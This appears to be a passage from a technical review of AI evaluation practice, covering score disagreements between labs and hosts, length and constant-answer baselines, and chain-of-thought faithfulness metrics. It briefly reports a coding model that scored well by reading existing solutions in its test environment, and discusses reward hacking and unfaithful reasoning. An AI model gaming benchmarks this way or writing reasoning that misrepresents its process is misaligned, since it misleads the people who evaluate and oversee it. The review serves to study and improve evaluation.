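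Part of the disagreement comes from which runs each institute counted. Singapore excluded 17 runs of the Korean tasks because they hit the limit, while Korea recorded no such runs. If those runs count as failures, model C's score in Singapore falls from 65.4% to 56.7%, and its gap to the Korean score shrinks from 15 points to 7. The safety scores have a similar weakness, because both institutes left out criteria the agent never got far enough to break. For model C on the Korean tasks, this removed 2.5% of the safety criteria in Singapore and 19.1% in Korea. Neither exclusion explains why model B lost its lead on Singapore's tasks, where no run hit the limit. The two pipelines differ in too many ways to identify the cause from the scores.

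### Developers' scores and independent ones

Comparing a developer's score with an outside evaluator's is also a comparison between laboratories, though the developer has an interest in a high score. That interest seems to make little difference on simple tests. According to Epoch AI, developers' reported scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs, although its post doesn't list the pairs of scores.

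A gap between scores is more likely with agents, and it does not necessarily mean that anyone cheated. OpenAI, like MiniMax on tau-bench, reports better results through its own interface. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain is up to 3% over the standard interface that many evaluators use for all models.

The developer's score can also be wrong in a way that a faithful rerun would repeat. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that an outside developer then found that the test environment contained each project's full history, including later changes. The model had been reading existing solutions there instead of solving the problems.

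### Every Eval Ever

Comparisons like these need records of how each laboratory got its score. Every Eval Ever is a public database that stores results in a common format. It grew out of a 2024 workshop called Evaluating Evaluations, and researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich are among its leaders. Each record has four blocks of information:

- who produced the result, and how
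- which model they tested, and whether they ran it themselves or reached it through a hosting service
- the generation settings, such as temperature
- what the score means and how to read it

Contributors can add the model's individual replies, and they can leave fields blank. If two records conflict, the database keeps both. Tools convert results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the size of the database at more than 22,000 model results across 2,200 benchmarks, and elsewhere at about 230,000 evaluation results, without explaining how the two units differ. The records are thin. Model providers disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time and named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time. If an exact rerun requires both, at most about one published score in fifty qualifies. (This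 is too harsh for closed models that only their developers serve, since the platform is obvious.)

A score with missing details may still be reproducible. The project's researchers reran tasks from the HELM leaderboard. Most results matched the official ones, and the researchers traced the mismatches to faults in the procedure. HELM documents its runs unusually well, though, so this is probably a favourable case. The researchers estimate that reproducing the database's aggregated results would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs.

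### One model, fifteen hosts

Leaving out the platform matters most for open models, because anyone may download and serve them and many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on GPQA-Diamond through various providers, averaging four runs for each and keeping everything else constant. The Decoder reports that, of the 15 providers on Epoch AI's chart, the best scored around 80% and the worst, Mancer and AtlasCloud, scored below 40%.

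Epoch AI found several faults behind the spread. Some providers rejected requests because they had received too many. Others returned empty replies, or replies that ended before the length limit. A few enforced a lower limit than they advertised, which cut off the model's reasoning. Less often, a reply took longer than the ten minutes allowed, or the model repeated itself until it ran out of space.

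Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed. A model with a real accuracy of 80% would therefore score 40% through a provider that failed on half the questions but otherwise served the model perfectly. Such a score is useful to a company choosing a host, but it is badly wrong as a measurement of GLM-4.6. Epoch AI normally resolves these errors before publishing scores on its own benchmarking site. Excluding failed requests from the total would not fully correct the score, because a reply that breaks off early looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

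Even with the same provider, results may depend on how the evaluator connects to it. Fireworks scored around 80% when Epoch AI connected to it directly, but through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, some requests were rejected and some replies were cut off. When Epoch AI used OpenRouter to test another open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, on Amazon's service, the chosen reasoning level never reached Amazon, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

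*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar test of the same model on a mathematics competition, with 32 runs per provider. Six providers had a median score of 93.3%. Microsoft's Azure had 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models, had 36.7%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored the requested reasoning level and always used "medium". Five days after Willison's post, updated results showed Azure at 93.3%, with the model's name and weights unchanged.

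### Running the same test ten weeks later

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) examines what happens over time to a whole study, Sarkar's own. In that study, eight open models read each prompt and listed its parts, such as rules and conditions, giving each part a label. Each model did this two to five times per prompt. Agreement between two runs was the number of labels they shared divided by the number of different labels across the two runs. If one run lists a, b and c and the next lists b, c and d, they share two of four labels and score 0.5. Sarkar ranked the models by their average agreement, which ranged from 0.39 to 0.96.

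Sarkar then audited seven claims and assumptions behind the results. To test the ranking, Sarkar resampled the prompts 10,000 times and reranked the models each time.

| Claim or assumption | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least consistent model | Holds: last in 99% of the resamples |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most consistent model | Not supported: first in only 68% |
| The ranking doesn't depend on how repeated measurements are merged | Fails: another reasonable rule changes four of eight rows |
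| Results settle down after a certain number of runs | Depends on how one tolerance is read: 80 or 50 of 98 cases settle early |
| DeepSeek and Zhipu models can't be reached | Withdrawn: the study's own software may have been at fault |
| A consistent answer is a correct one | Not supported: the two rankings differ |
| Others can rerun the study | No: four of the eight models are gone |

Only the first claim held up well. The supposed winner had completed 3 prompts and the runner-up 22, so the data could hardly show which was better. The merging rule affected the results because Sarkar had measured some prompts in more than one session. Preferring the session with the larger budget gave perfect agreement in 27.6% of all model-prompt combinations, while preferring the earliest gave 20.5%. The claim about DeepSeek and Zhipu probably came from a 60-second timeout, since the software recorded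 any slower reply as a failed connection. Sarkar can't confirm this because the host has withdrawn those models.

The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. When Sarkar checked on 17 August, the host still served gpt-oss:20b, gpt-oss:120b, mistral-large-3 and minimax-m2.7, but it had retired the other four ranked models. Of the 15 models mentioned in the study, ten were gone. The one claim that held up can still be retested, but the host no longer serves either contender for first place. Both are open models, so someone could run them elsewhere, but any difference in results could then come from the change of host or the change of date. Closed models can't be rerun this way. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who couldn't repeat their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003.

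Sarkar could still recalculate much of the analysis because the study had saved 293 raw outputs, which is a strong argument for saving outputs as well as scores. The audit covers only one specialised task on one host, so it can't show how often evaluations fail in these ways.

A silent change to a hosted model is worse than its retirement, because the evaluator gets no error message. Sarkar requested models by name and had no way to verify which weights produced the responses. If a hosted model scores 70% in January and 64% in June, the metric may be noisy, the host may have changed its software, or the developer may have changed the model. A laboratory can narrow this down by keeping an open model on its own hardware and testing it on both dates. If the open model's score stays the same while the hosted model's score moves by more than the usual variation between runs, the change is probably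 on the host's side. If both scores move, the laboratory should first check its own harness.

When METR changed its tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. Retesting keeps old and new results comparable, but only for models that are still available.

### What outside evaluators should report

OpenAI's recommendations for third-party evaluations start with the claim that a test should support. An evaluator may want to show what a model can do at its best, how two models compare under the same conditions, or whether safeguards withstand a determined attacker. The report should state which of these it is testing and give enough detail about the tasks to show what they measure. It should also describe:

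- the model, with its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the methods used to get the best performance
- the checks for problems such as reward hacking, refusals and leaked answers

These details would explain many of the disagreements above. For example, when the UK's institute raised the token budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Two laboratories using different budgets could therefore publish very different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

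But the list leaves out the date of the run, the hosting service and the model's raw replies, which were needed to explain the Azure, GLM-4.6 and GSM8K cases. OpenAI also doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test a model's inclinations, such as a tendency to deceive, as opposed to its abilities. It suggests its own open-source Codex software as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents, although a rival's model may work less well in it.

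The largest gap is an exception for "any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI doesn't say who decides when it applies, or whether the report must mention what it left out. Some secrecy is reasonable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an essay in which Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold material such as biological-weapons questions and methods for defeating safeguards. A temperature setting, a date or the name of a host is hardly sensitive in that way, so evaluators can normally publish these even when the tasks must stay secret.

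## Tests against response length and constant answers

Suppose a new metric for detecting false answers is tested on pairs of one true and one false answer, and it gives the false answer the worse score 75% of the time. If picking the longer answer as the false one works 74% of the time, the metric's result is weak evidence that it detects falsehood.

In this kind of test, the evaluator scores a predictor that has almost no information about the property, using the same procedure as for the metric, and checks how much of the metric's performance it matches. A constant answer (say, "unsafe" for every case) shows how many points a predictor can score without distinguishing between cases. A length baseline, which uses only the length of each answer, shows how well a trivial feature performs on the same data. Both take little computation and usually need no new run of the model.

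Matching a baseline's accuracy doesn't prove that a metric is redundant, because two predictors that are each right 75% of the time may be right about different answers. Only a test of incremental validity can show whether the metric adds anything to the baseline.

### What a constant answer earns

R-Judge is one of the agent-safety benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited. It gives a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of records called unsafe that really are, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

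F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a program that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply p, the share of records that are unsafe. Therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge p is 0.527, so the program scores 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690 without reading any records. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

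This happens because F1 does not directly count harmless records that are correctly cleared. False alarms lower precision, but when more than half of the records are unsafe, even flagging every harmless record has a limited effect on F1. Results from two real models show how little F1 can reveal. Their recall, and the F1 for Llama-3.1-8B, are calculated from other rates that Wang and colleagues published.

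| | Unsafe records flagged | Harmless records flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 100% | 96% | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | about 55% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly every record as unsafe, while o3-mini misses almost half of the unsafe records but rarely flags a harmless one. A developer would use these two models very differently, but their F1 scores don't reflect the difference. Balanced accuracy reflects it because it averages the share of unsafe records caught and the share of harmless records cleared, so any constant answer scores 0.5. The share of harmless records cleared is not enough on its own, since a program that always answers "harmless" would score 100%.

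The F1 score from labeling every case unsafe rises with the share of unsafe cases, from 0.18 when 10% are unsafe to 0.95 when 90% are. An F1 of 0.90 would be excellent at 10% but worse than this constant answer at 90%, so F1 scores from sets with different shares of unsafe cases are not comparable.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested detectors on agents that make up details the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. Semantic entropy, an established method based on how much a model's answers vary, had an F1 of 0.623, which they put at the level of a detector that always answers yes. This is consistent with the class shares, because 46% of the cases it judged were made up, and always answering yes would score 0.63 on them. Their own detector scored 0.870, but on a set that also included calls to the wrong tool. Only 35% of that set counted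 as made up, so always answering yes would score 0.52 there. Their detector's advantage is therefore larger than the two F1 scores suggest.

Semantic entropy ranked the cases slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.639, but its yes-or-no verdicts lost that information. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. It doesn't depend on p, and a detector that gives every case the same score gets 0.5.

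The same check can expose a weak judge. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) used a language model to decide whether descriptions of chest X-rays contained errors, and validated it on 210 descriptions that people had also labelled. The judge's F1 was 0.907, but the annotators had found errors in 172 of the 210 descriptions, so a judge that always answered "error" would have scored 0.901. The language model recognised only 4 of the 38 clean descriptions. Wang and Li attribute its low chance-corrected agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15) to the shortage of clean descriptions, and treat F1 as the main result. Clean descriptions were scarce, but recognising 4 of 38 is still poor, and the F1 score doesn't show this. Their main error rates come from a separate keyword program, which agreed with the annotators much better (a kappa of 0.87).

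An agent that always gives the same response can also score well on consistency metrics. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, gave agents the same task in different languages and compared the sequences of tools they used. An agent that always stopped at once would be perfectly consistent. Something similar happened with GPT-OSS-120B, which produced no readable sequence in 76.4% of its runs. Because two empty sequences counted as identical, it got the two highest raw consistency scores in the study. Mukherjee and colleagues then dropped every pair that included an empty sequence. They also measured the similarity of sequences from different tasks. The average was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a raw score of 0.60 would show almost no consistency.

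### Length against hallucination detectors

A detector that gives every answer the same score gets an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, but one that scores answers only by their length can still score well. Researchers have tested length baselines most directly in hallucination detection. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty instead of checking facts. Semantic entropy samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations vary between the answers.

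*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares these and four other detectors with three baselines that use only length:

- Len is the length of a single answer.
- Mean-Len is the average length of ten answers to the same question.
- Std-Len is the standard deviation of those ten lengths.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets: real Google searches (NQ-Open), trivia (TriviaQA), and a reading test given without its passages (SQuAD). GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three datasets, with and without five solved examples in the prompt.

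| Detector | Llama, with examples | Llama, without | Mistral, with examples | Mistral, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.656 |
| Len | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.693 | 0.644 |
| Mean-Len | 0.721 | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.645 |
| Std-Len | 0.751 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.530 |

Eigenscore does badly against the length baselines. With examples in the prompt, one of them beats it on each model, and without examples Eigenscore leads by only about 0.01. Its scores correlate with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it probably detects mainly long answers.

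Semantic entropy does better, beating every length baseline in all four columns by 0.02 to 0.08. Across the twelve combinations of dataset, model and prompt, the best length baseline tied with it once and beat it once. The paper's general claim that length often matches or exceeds sophisticated detectors is therefore too strong for semantic entropy. But a lead of 0.02 is small for a method that must compare the meanings of ten answers.

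The choice of length baseline also matters. Std-Len is the best of the three for Llama with examples but close to chance for Mistral without them. An evaluator who reports only the best of several baselines overstates how well length performs, just as a developer who reports only the best version of a new metric overstates how well the metric performs. Mean-Len would have been the safest choice to fix in advance. The researchers also never combined length with a detector in one prediction, so we can't tell from their results how much Eigenscore adds to length, if anything.

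Wang and Li collected 15,408 responses by asking six models to describe 856 chest X-rays, using three kinds of request. A logistic regression on response length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the models' stated confidence, the kind of request and the complexity of the X-ray raised this only to 0.858.

The first of these numbers is odd. A logistic regression with one input ranks the outputs in the same order as that input, so its AUROC should equal the 0.782 that Wang and Li report for raw length. They may have fitted the regressions to a subset of the outputs, such as those with a readable confidence, but they don't explain the difference.

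Much of length's ability to predict errors also comes from differences between kinds of request. The models wrote about 1,900 characters on average when asked for a differential diagnosis (a list of possible conditions), and for the five models that generate text, at least 96% of these outputs contained an error. They wrote about 300 characters for yes-or-no questions and made far fewer errors. A program given only the length can therefore guess which kind of request the model received. Within a single kind of request, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions, the last slightly worse than chance.

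Part of the remaining effect is arithmetic, because an output counted as wrong if it contained at least one error. If every sentence has a 5% chance of error, a two-sentence answer has a 10% chance of containing one and a twenty-sentence answer has a 64% chance. Length would then predict errors very well even though longer answers are no less accurate per sentence.

### When the labels depend on length

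The Illusion of Progress results above use labels from a language-model judge. Much earlier work used ROUGE, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference, and counted any answer with a ROUGE score below 0.3 as a hallucination. For an answer of n words that contains a one-word reference, precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so

ROUGE = 2 / (n + 1)

This is the constant-answer formula again with p = 1/n. A model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a twelve-word sentence ending in the right year, 1813. The reference was "1813", so the reply scores 2/13 = 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. Every correct reply of six words or more to a question with a one-word reference also counts as a hallucination.

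Response length is a much better detector under ROUGE labels than under the judge's labels. For Mistral without examples, Len's average AUROC is 0.908 with ROUGE and 0.644 with the judge. Detectors that correlate with length also score higher under ROUGE labels. Eigenscore falls from 0.817 to 0.656 when the judge replaces ROUGE, and semantic entropy falls from 0.782 to 0.712. On NQ-Open, ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while the judge marked 39% as correct.

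A metric and the labels used to validate it can share a bias and seem to confirm each other. Santilli and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that such a shared bias systematically distorts AUROC rankings. Of the seven labelling methods they tested, language-model judges were the least affected by response length.

Labels can also depend on answer length. In *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated how relevant answers were, and one gave somewhat higher ratings to longer answers, with a correlation of about 0.19. An evaluator should therefore run the length baseline against the labels before running it against the metric. If length alone predicts the labels almost perfectly, the labels are probably at fault.

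### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks models by their answers to 805 instructions. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. The judge tended to choose longer answers, so developers could climb the ranking by making their models wordier.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues corrected the scores with a logistic regression. For each instruction, the regression predicts the probability that the model beats the baseline:

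P(win) = σ(quality + length + difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quality term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and levels off for very large differences. The difficulty term lets that advantage vary with the instruction.

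The corrected score estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To calculate it, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose that for every instruction the quality term is 0.1, the length term is 0.7 and the difficulty term is 0. The raw win rate is σ(0.8) = 69% and the corrected one is σ(0.1) = 52%, so most of the model's lead came from length.

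The correction raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. It also made the scores harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be either concise or wordy, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

Better agreement with voters doesn't mean the bias is gone, because people may favour long answers too. Chatbot Arena later added its own adjustment for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. Leaderboards based on preferences now correct for length, but the correction depends on an assumption about what length means.

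### Metrics that kept their signal

RECOM shows that a metric can pass a length test for one purpose and fail it for another. Krishnappa and colleagues collected open-ended questions from the forum r/AskReddit and had five open models answer 11,528 of them. They then used 21 metrics to measure how closely each answer resembled the replies people had posted.

The first test checked whether a measure responds to content at all. It compared a model's answers to these questions with the same answers shuffled, so that every question had an answer meant for another. Both sets contain the same texts, and therefore the same lengths. If a measure gives higher average scores to the original pairs, the distribution of lengths can't be the reason.

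Length could still make the gap between real and shuffled scores bigger for some questions than for others. Krishnappa and colleagues subtracted the shuffled score from the real one for every question and used the word counts of the answer and the replies to predict the difference. They ran 210 regressions, covering 21 measures, five models and two ways of combining the replies. Length explained a median of 3.4% of the variance, and less than 10% in 85% of the regressions. Nearly all the measures therefore detect something about content that isn't captured by word counts.

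The second test was whether a measure can say which model is better. BERTScore precision compares the words of an answer with those of a reply, using numerical representations of their meaning, and it separated the five models more than any other measure did. Here are its scores next to the average length of each model's answers:

| Model | Average words per answer | BERTScore precision |
|---|---|---|
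| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 86.7 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 86.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 85.2 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 84.8 |

Ranking the models by score gives the same order as ranking them by answer length, from shortest to longest. Krishnappa and colleagues fitted a single line for the effect of word count on score across all the answers, then compared the models' residuals. The largest difference between two models fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09.

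The largest difference between models on MoverScore, another measure based on meaning, only fell from 0.37 to 0.34, so MoverScore is picking up some difference other than length. But it was only moderately good at telling real pairs from shuffled ones. Cosine similarity, which compares the overall meaning of two texts, was the best at that but could hardly tell the models apart. The study had no human ratings of the answers, so these results don't show that MoverScore measures quality.

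Mukherjee and colleagues controlled for length more strictly than fitting a straight line would. They grouped pairs of tool sequences by length, then gave each length the same weight in the same-language comparisons as in the cross-language ones. Agents repeated their tool sequences more closely when they saw a task again in the same language than when the language changed. With sampling randomness turned off, this gap averaged 0.231 before matching for length and 0.207 after, and it stayed positive in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Length can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

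Matching sequences by length can also reverse a conclusion. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the agents' translation tool, raw agreement between languages rose for all four models, which would suggest that translation had made them less consistent. But the sequences were also shorter without the tool, and shorter sequences get higher similarity scores. For Gemma-3-27B, a raw gain of 0.023 became a loss of about 0.04 after matching. From results on separate benchmarks, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that removing the tool did harm in three of the four models, but the pooled figures are clear only for Gemma. For two of the other models, the sign of the change depends on which set of lengths the comparison uses as its standard.

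### Confounder or part of quality

All of these adjustments are open to the objection that longer answers may be longer because they are better. A doctor's reply that lists three side effects and a warning needs more words than one that lists a single side effect. If a developer trains a model to include such warnings, its answers get longer and its win rate rises. A length correction will then remove part of an improvement that users would want.

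A developer might instead train a model to repeat itself. Its answers also get longer, and a judge biased toward long text also prefers them. Here length is a confounder, something that raises the score without improving the answer, and removing its effect makes the score more accurate. In the first case, length lies on the path from the improvement to the score, so removing its effect hides the improvement. The two cases may produce identical data, with longer answers winning more often and a regression of wins on length giving the same slope.

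This objection applies to the RECOM adjustment. Qwen2.5 wrote the shortest answers and got the highest BERTScore precision. If its answers were in fact the best, a single line fitted across all five models would count some of that quality as an effect of length and subtract it. The three language-model judges also found little difference between the models, which is some reason to doubt that Qwen2.5's answers were better, though the judges too may have missed a real difference.

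Another problem with AlpacaEval's counterfactual is that the regression has to extrapolate from answers similar in length to the baseline's. A model that writes 400 words where the baseline writes 150 may never have produced a 150-word answer to most of the instructions, and the answers that are close to that length may come from unusually simple instructions. The difficulty term helps only if it captures what makes those instructions unusual.

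The correct adjustment also depends on the purpose. A company that pays by the word, or whose users read on phones, has good reason to measure quality at a given length. A hospital that wants to know whether a report mentions every abnormality shouldn't correct for length. It makes more sense to publish the raw score, the adjusted score and the average length together than to publish only the adjusted score.

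### Setting the length by instruction

An experiment can separate the effects of sequence length and task difficulty, which a regression on existing results can't do reliably. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average length of a tool sequence explained 67% of the variance in raw agreement across their benchmarks and models. Longer sequences might themselves lower agreement, but harder tasks also need more steps, and agents may be less consistent on hard tasks regardless of length.

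They therefore controlled the length by instructing each agent to use at most two actions, at least five, or at least eight, while keeping the tasks, languages and other settings the same. The experiment covered 271,200 runs across two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Average length rose across the three conditions as intended, from 2.9 to 6.3 to 9.1 actions for Gemma and from 3.5 to 5.7 to 8.7 for Qwen3.

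The outcome was policy retention, which is an agent's agreement with itself across languages divided by its agreement when it repeats the task in the same language. Retention changed by 6.0 points in one model and 6.9 in the other, even though the division should cancel the effect of length, since longer sequences lower both kinds of agreement. Task difficulty can't explain the change because every condition used the same tasks. Without the instruction, four very different models had scored within 2.6 points of one another, so a modest change in sequence length could easily reorder them.

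Sequence length affected the two models in opposite directions. In Qwen3, longer sequences meant lower retention at each step. Gemma's retention was lowest with the shortest sequences, at 0.769, and rose to 0.829 when it had to use at least five actions. A regression that fits one slope for both models would be wrong about at least one of them, and the adjusted scores would be wrong too.

Even an experiment like this changes more than length. An agent that must make at least eight tool calls may add pointless ones, and these may differ between languages more than the calls it would have chosen freely. The results therefore may not apply when an agent makes a longer sequence of calls because the task requires it.

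They also can't show whether the longer sequences were better, so settling the objection about quality requires an independent measure of it. An evaluator could have one model write a short and a long answer to each question, and ask specialists to count the correct and useful points in both. If the long answers contain no more useful points but still get a higher score from the metric, the evaluator should correct for length. If the useful points and the score rise together, correcting for length would penalise the model for giving better answers.

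## Tests against accuracy and task difficulty

Researchers have tested metrics of chain-of-thought faithfulness against accuracy and task difficulty more thoroughly than any other metrics. Faithfulness is supposed to be separate from ability.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Auditors want to read these chains to find out why a model did something, which works only if the chains are faithful. Nobody can observe the process directly, so researchers have to infer faithfulness from the model's behavior.

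### Taking the reasoning away

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer based on what was left. If the answer had already stopped changing, the remaining sentences were probably post hoc, meaning that the model wrote them after the conclusion was settled. To compare models of different sizes, they used a cheaper version that removes the reasoning completely:

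unfaithfulness = questions answered the same with and without reasoning / all questions

Lanham and colleagues measured how often models in a family ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters changed their answers after reasoning. On seven of eight multiple-choice tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

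An able model will get a high score on easy questions however it uses its reasoning. For example, two hypothetical models might take a test with four options per question. If each model ignores its first answer and works the problem out again in writing, so that the written steps fully determine its second answer, then its two answers agree only when both happen to be right or the same wrong option.

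| Model | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 95% | 97% | 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 / 3 = 92% |
| Weak | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 3 = 32% |

Both models rely completely on their reasoning, but the stronger one scores 92% for unfaithfulness and the weaker one 32%. The stronger model could not have scored lower, because if it gets 95 of 100 questions right in one set of answers and 97 in the other, it must get at least 92 right in both.

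The original results show the same pattern. For their main model, Lanham and colleagues published an index of how much the answer changes when the reasoning is cut short. It was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems on which the model scored 28% without reasoning, and 0.02 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which it scored 96%. Across the eight tests, the rank correlation between the index and accuracy without reasoning is −0.92. Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model may depend more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. They also compared the index with the gain in accuracy from reasoning and found little relationship. An evaluator who checked only the gain would have missed the link with accuracy without reasoning.

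Addition problems allowed direct control over difficulty, since a sum of sixteen numbers is harder than a sum of two. At each model size, answers stayed the same more often on the easier sums.

The measure is still useful. A model that knows the answer to 7 + 5 doesn't need to write out the steps, and an auditor may want to know that. But the steps are not misleading just because the model didn't need them. Lanham and colleagues point out that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

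### Disguised accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with the same eight tests on fifteen open models from three families: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion).

Some of the small models had a habit of choosing a particular letter. A model that always answers A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks completely unfaithful, although its score says nothing about how it treats the content of its reasoning. Bentham and colleagues therefore asked each question again without reasoning, with the options in a different order, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They divided the original score by this share. Here is how the correction works for three idealised models:

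| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Able model from the example above | 92% | 25% | 3.7 |

The able model picks the right answer wherever it moves, so it repeats the letter only when the shuffle leaves that answer in place. Both ignorant models score 1.0, however they pick their answers. Since the share can't exceed 100%, dividing by it never lowers a score. The drop that Bentham and colleagues report for weak models must therefore be relative to the stronger ones. It is also debatable whether a model that answers A regardless of what it has just written should get a low unfaithfulness score.

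Accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variance in unfaithfulness before the correction (R-squared = 0.025) and 74% after it. Weak models had scored high on unfaithfulness because they repeated answer letters, and able models because they repeated correct answers. These two effects had hidden the link with accuracy.

The replication partly supported the original finding. Larger Llama 2 models still looked less faithful than smaller ones, with or without the correction. But the supposedly ideal size of 13 billion parameters did not hold across model families, since the Pythia models' uncorrected scores already worsened above 1 billion. Bentham and colleagues advised against using the rate at which answers change to measure faithfulness.

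An R-squared of 0.74 is strong evidence of redundancy, but it has two possible explanations. More capable models may be less faithful, or the metric may not distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that would have answered correctly without it. Separating these explanations requires a judgement of faithfulness independent of the metric.

### Faithfulness metrics against human labels

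All of these models are now old, but metrics that delete reasoning are still in use. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested one against FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 chains of thought that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The metric deletes one step at a time and averages how much the probability of the final answer changes. A high score is supposed to mean the reasoning is faithful. For example, if the answer has a probability of 0.9 with all three steps, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 with each step removed in turn, the changes are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and the score is 0.2.

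The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfaithful chains among 633 from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question and the chain but not the correct answer.

| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Prompted judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

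An AUROC of 0.349 is well below chance. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, the metric rates the unfaithful one as more faithful about 65% of the time. The inversion is strongest on correct answers, where chains labelled faithful averaged 0.230 and chains labelled unfaithful averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the able model above. A model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its answer hardly changes. A model that has built an argument around an answer it was given may not be able to repair the argument.

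The accuracy baseline in the last row of the table requires the answer key, so it isn't a usable detector, but it did at least as well as every purpose-built metric in the study except the judge. In the full set of labels, people marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful and only 14% of those with right answers. A metric can therefore appear to detect unfaithfulness by detecting wrong answers. Splitting the data by correctness removes that advantage. Among wrong answers, the judge was the only purpose-built metric detectably better than chance, and it did much worse there than on right answers.

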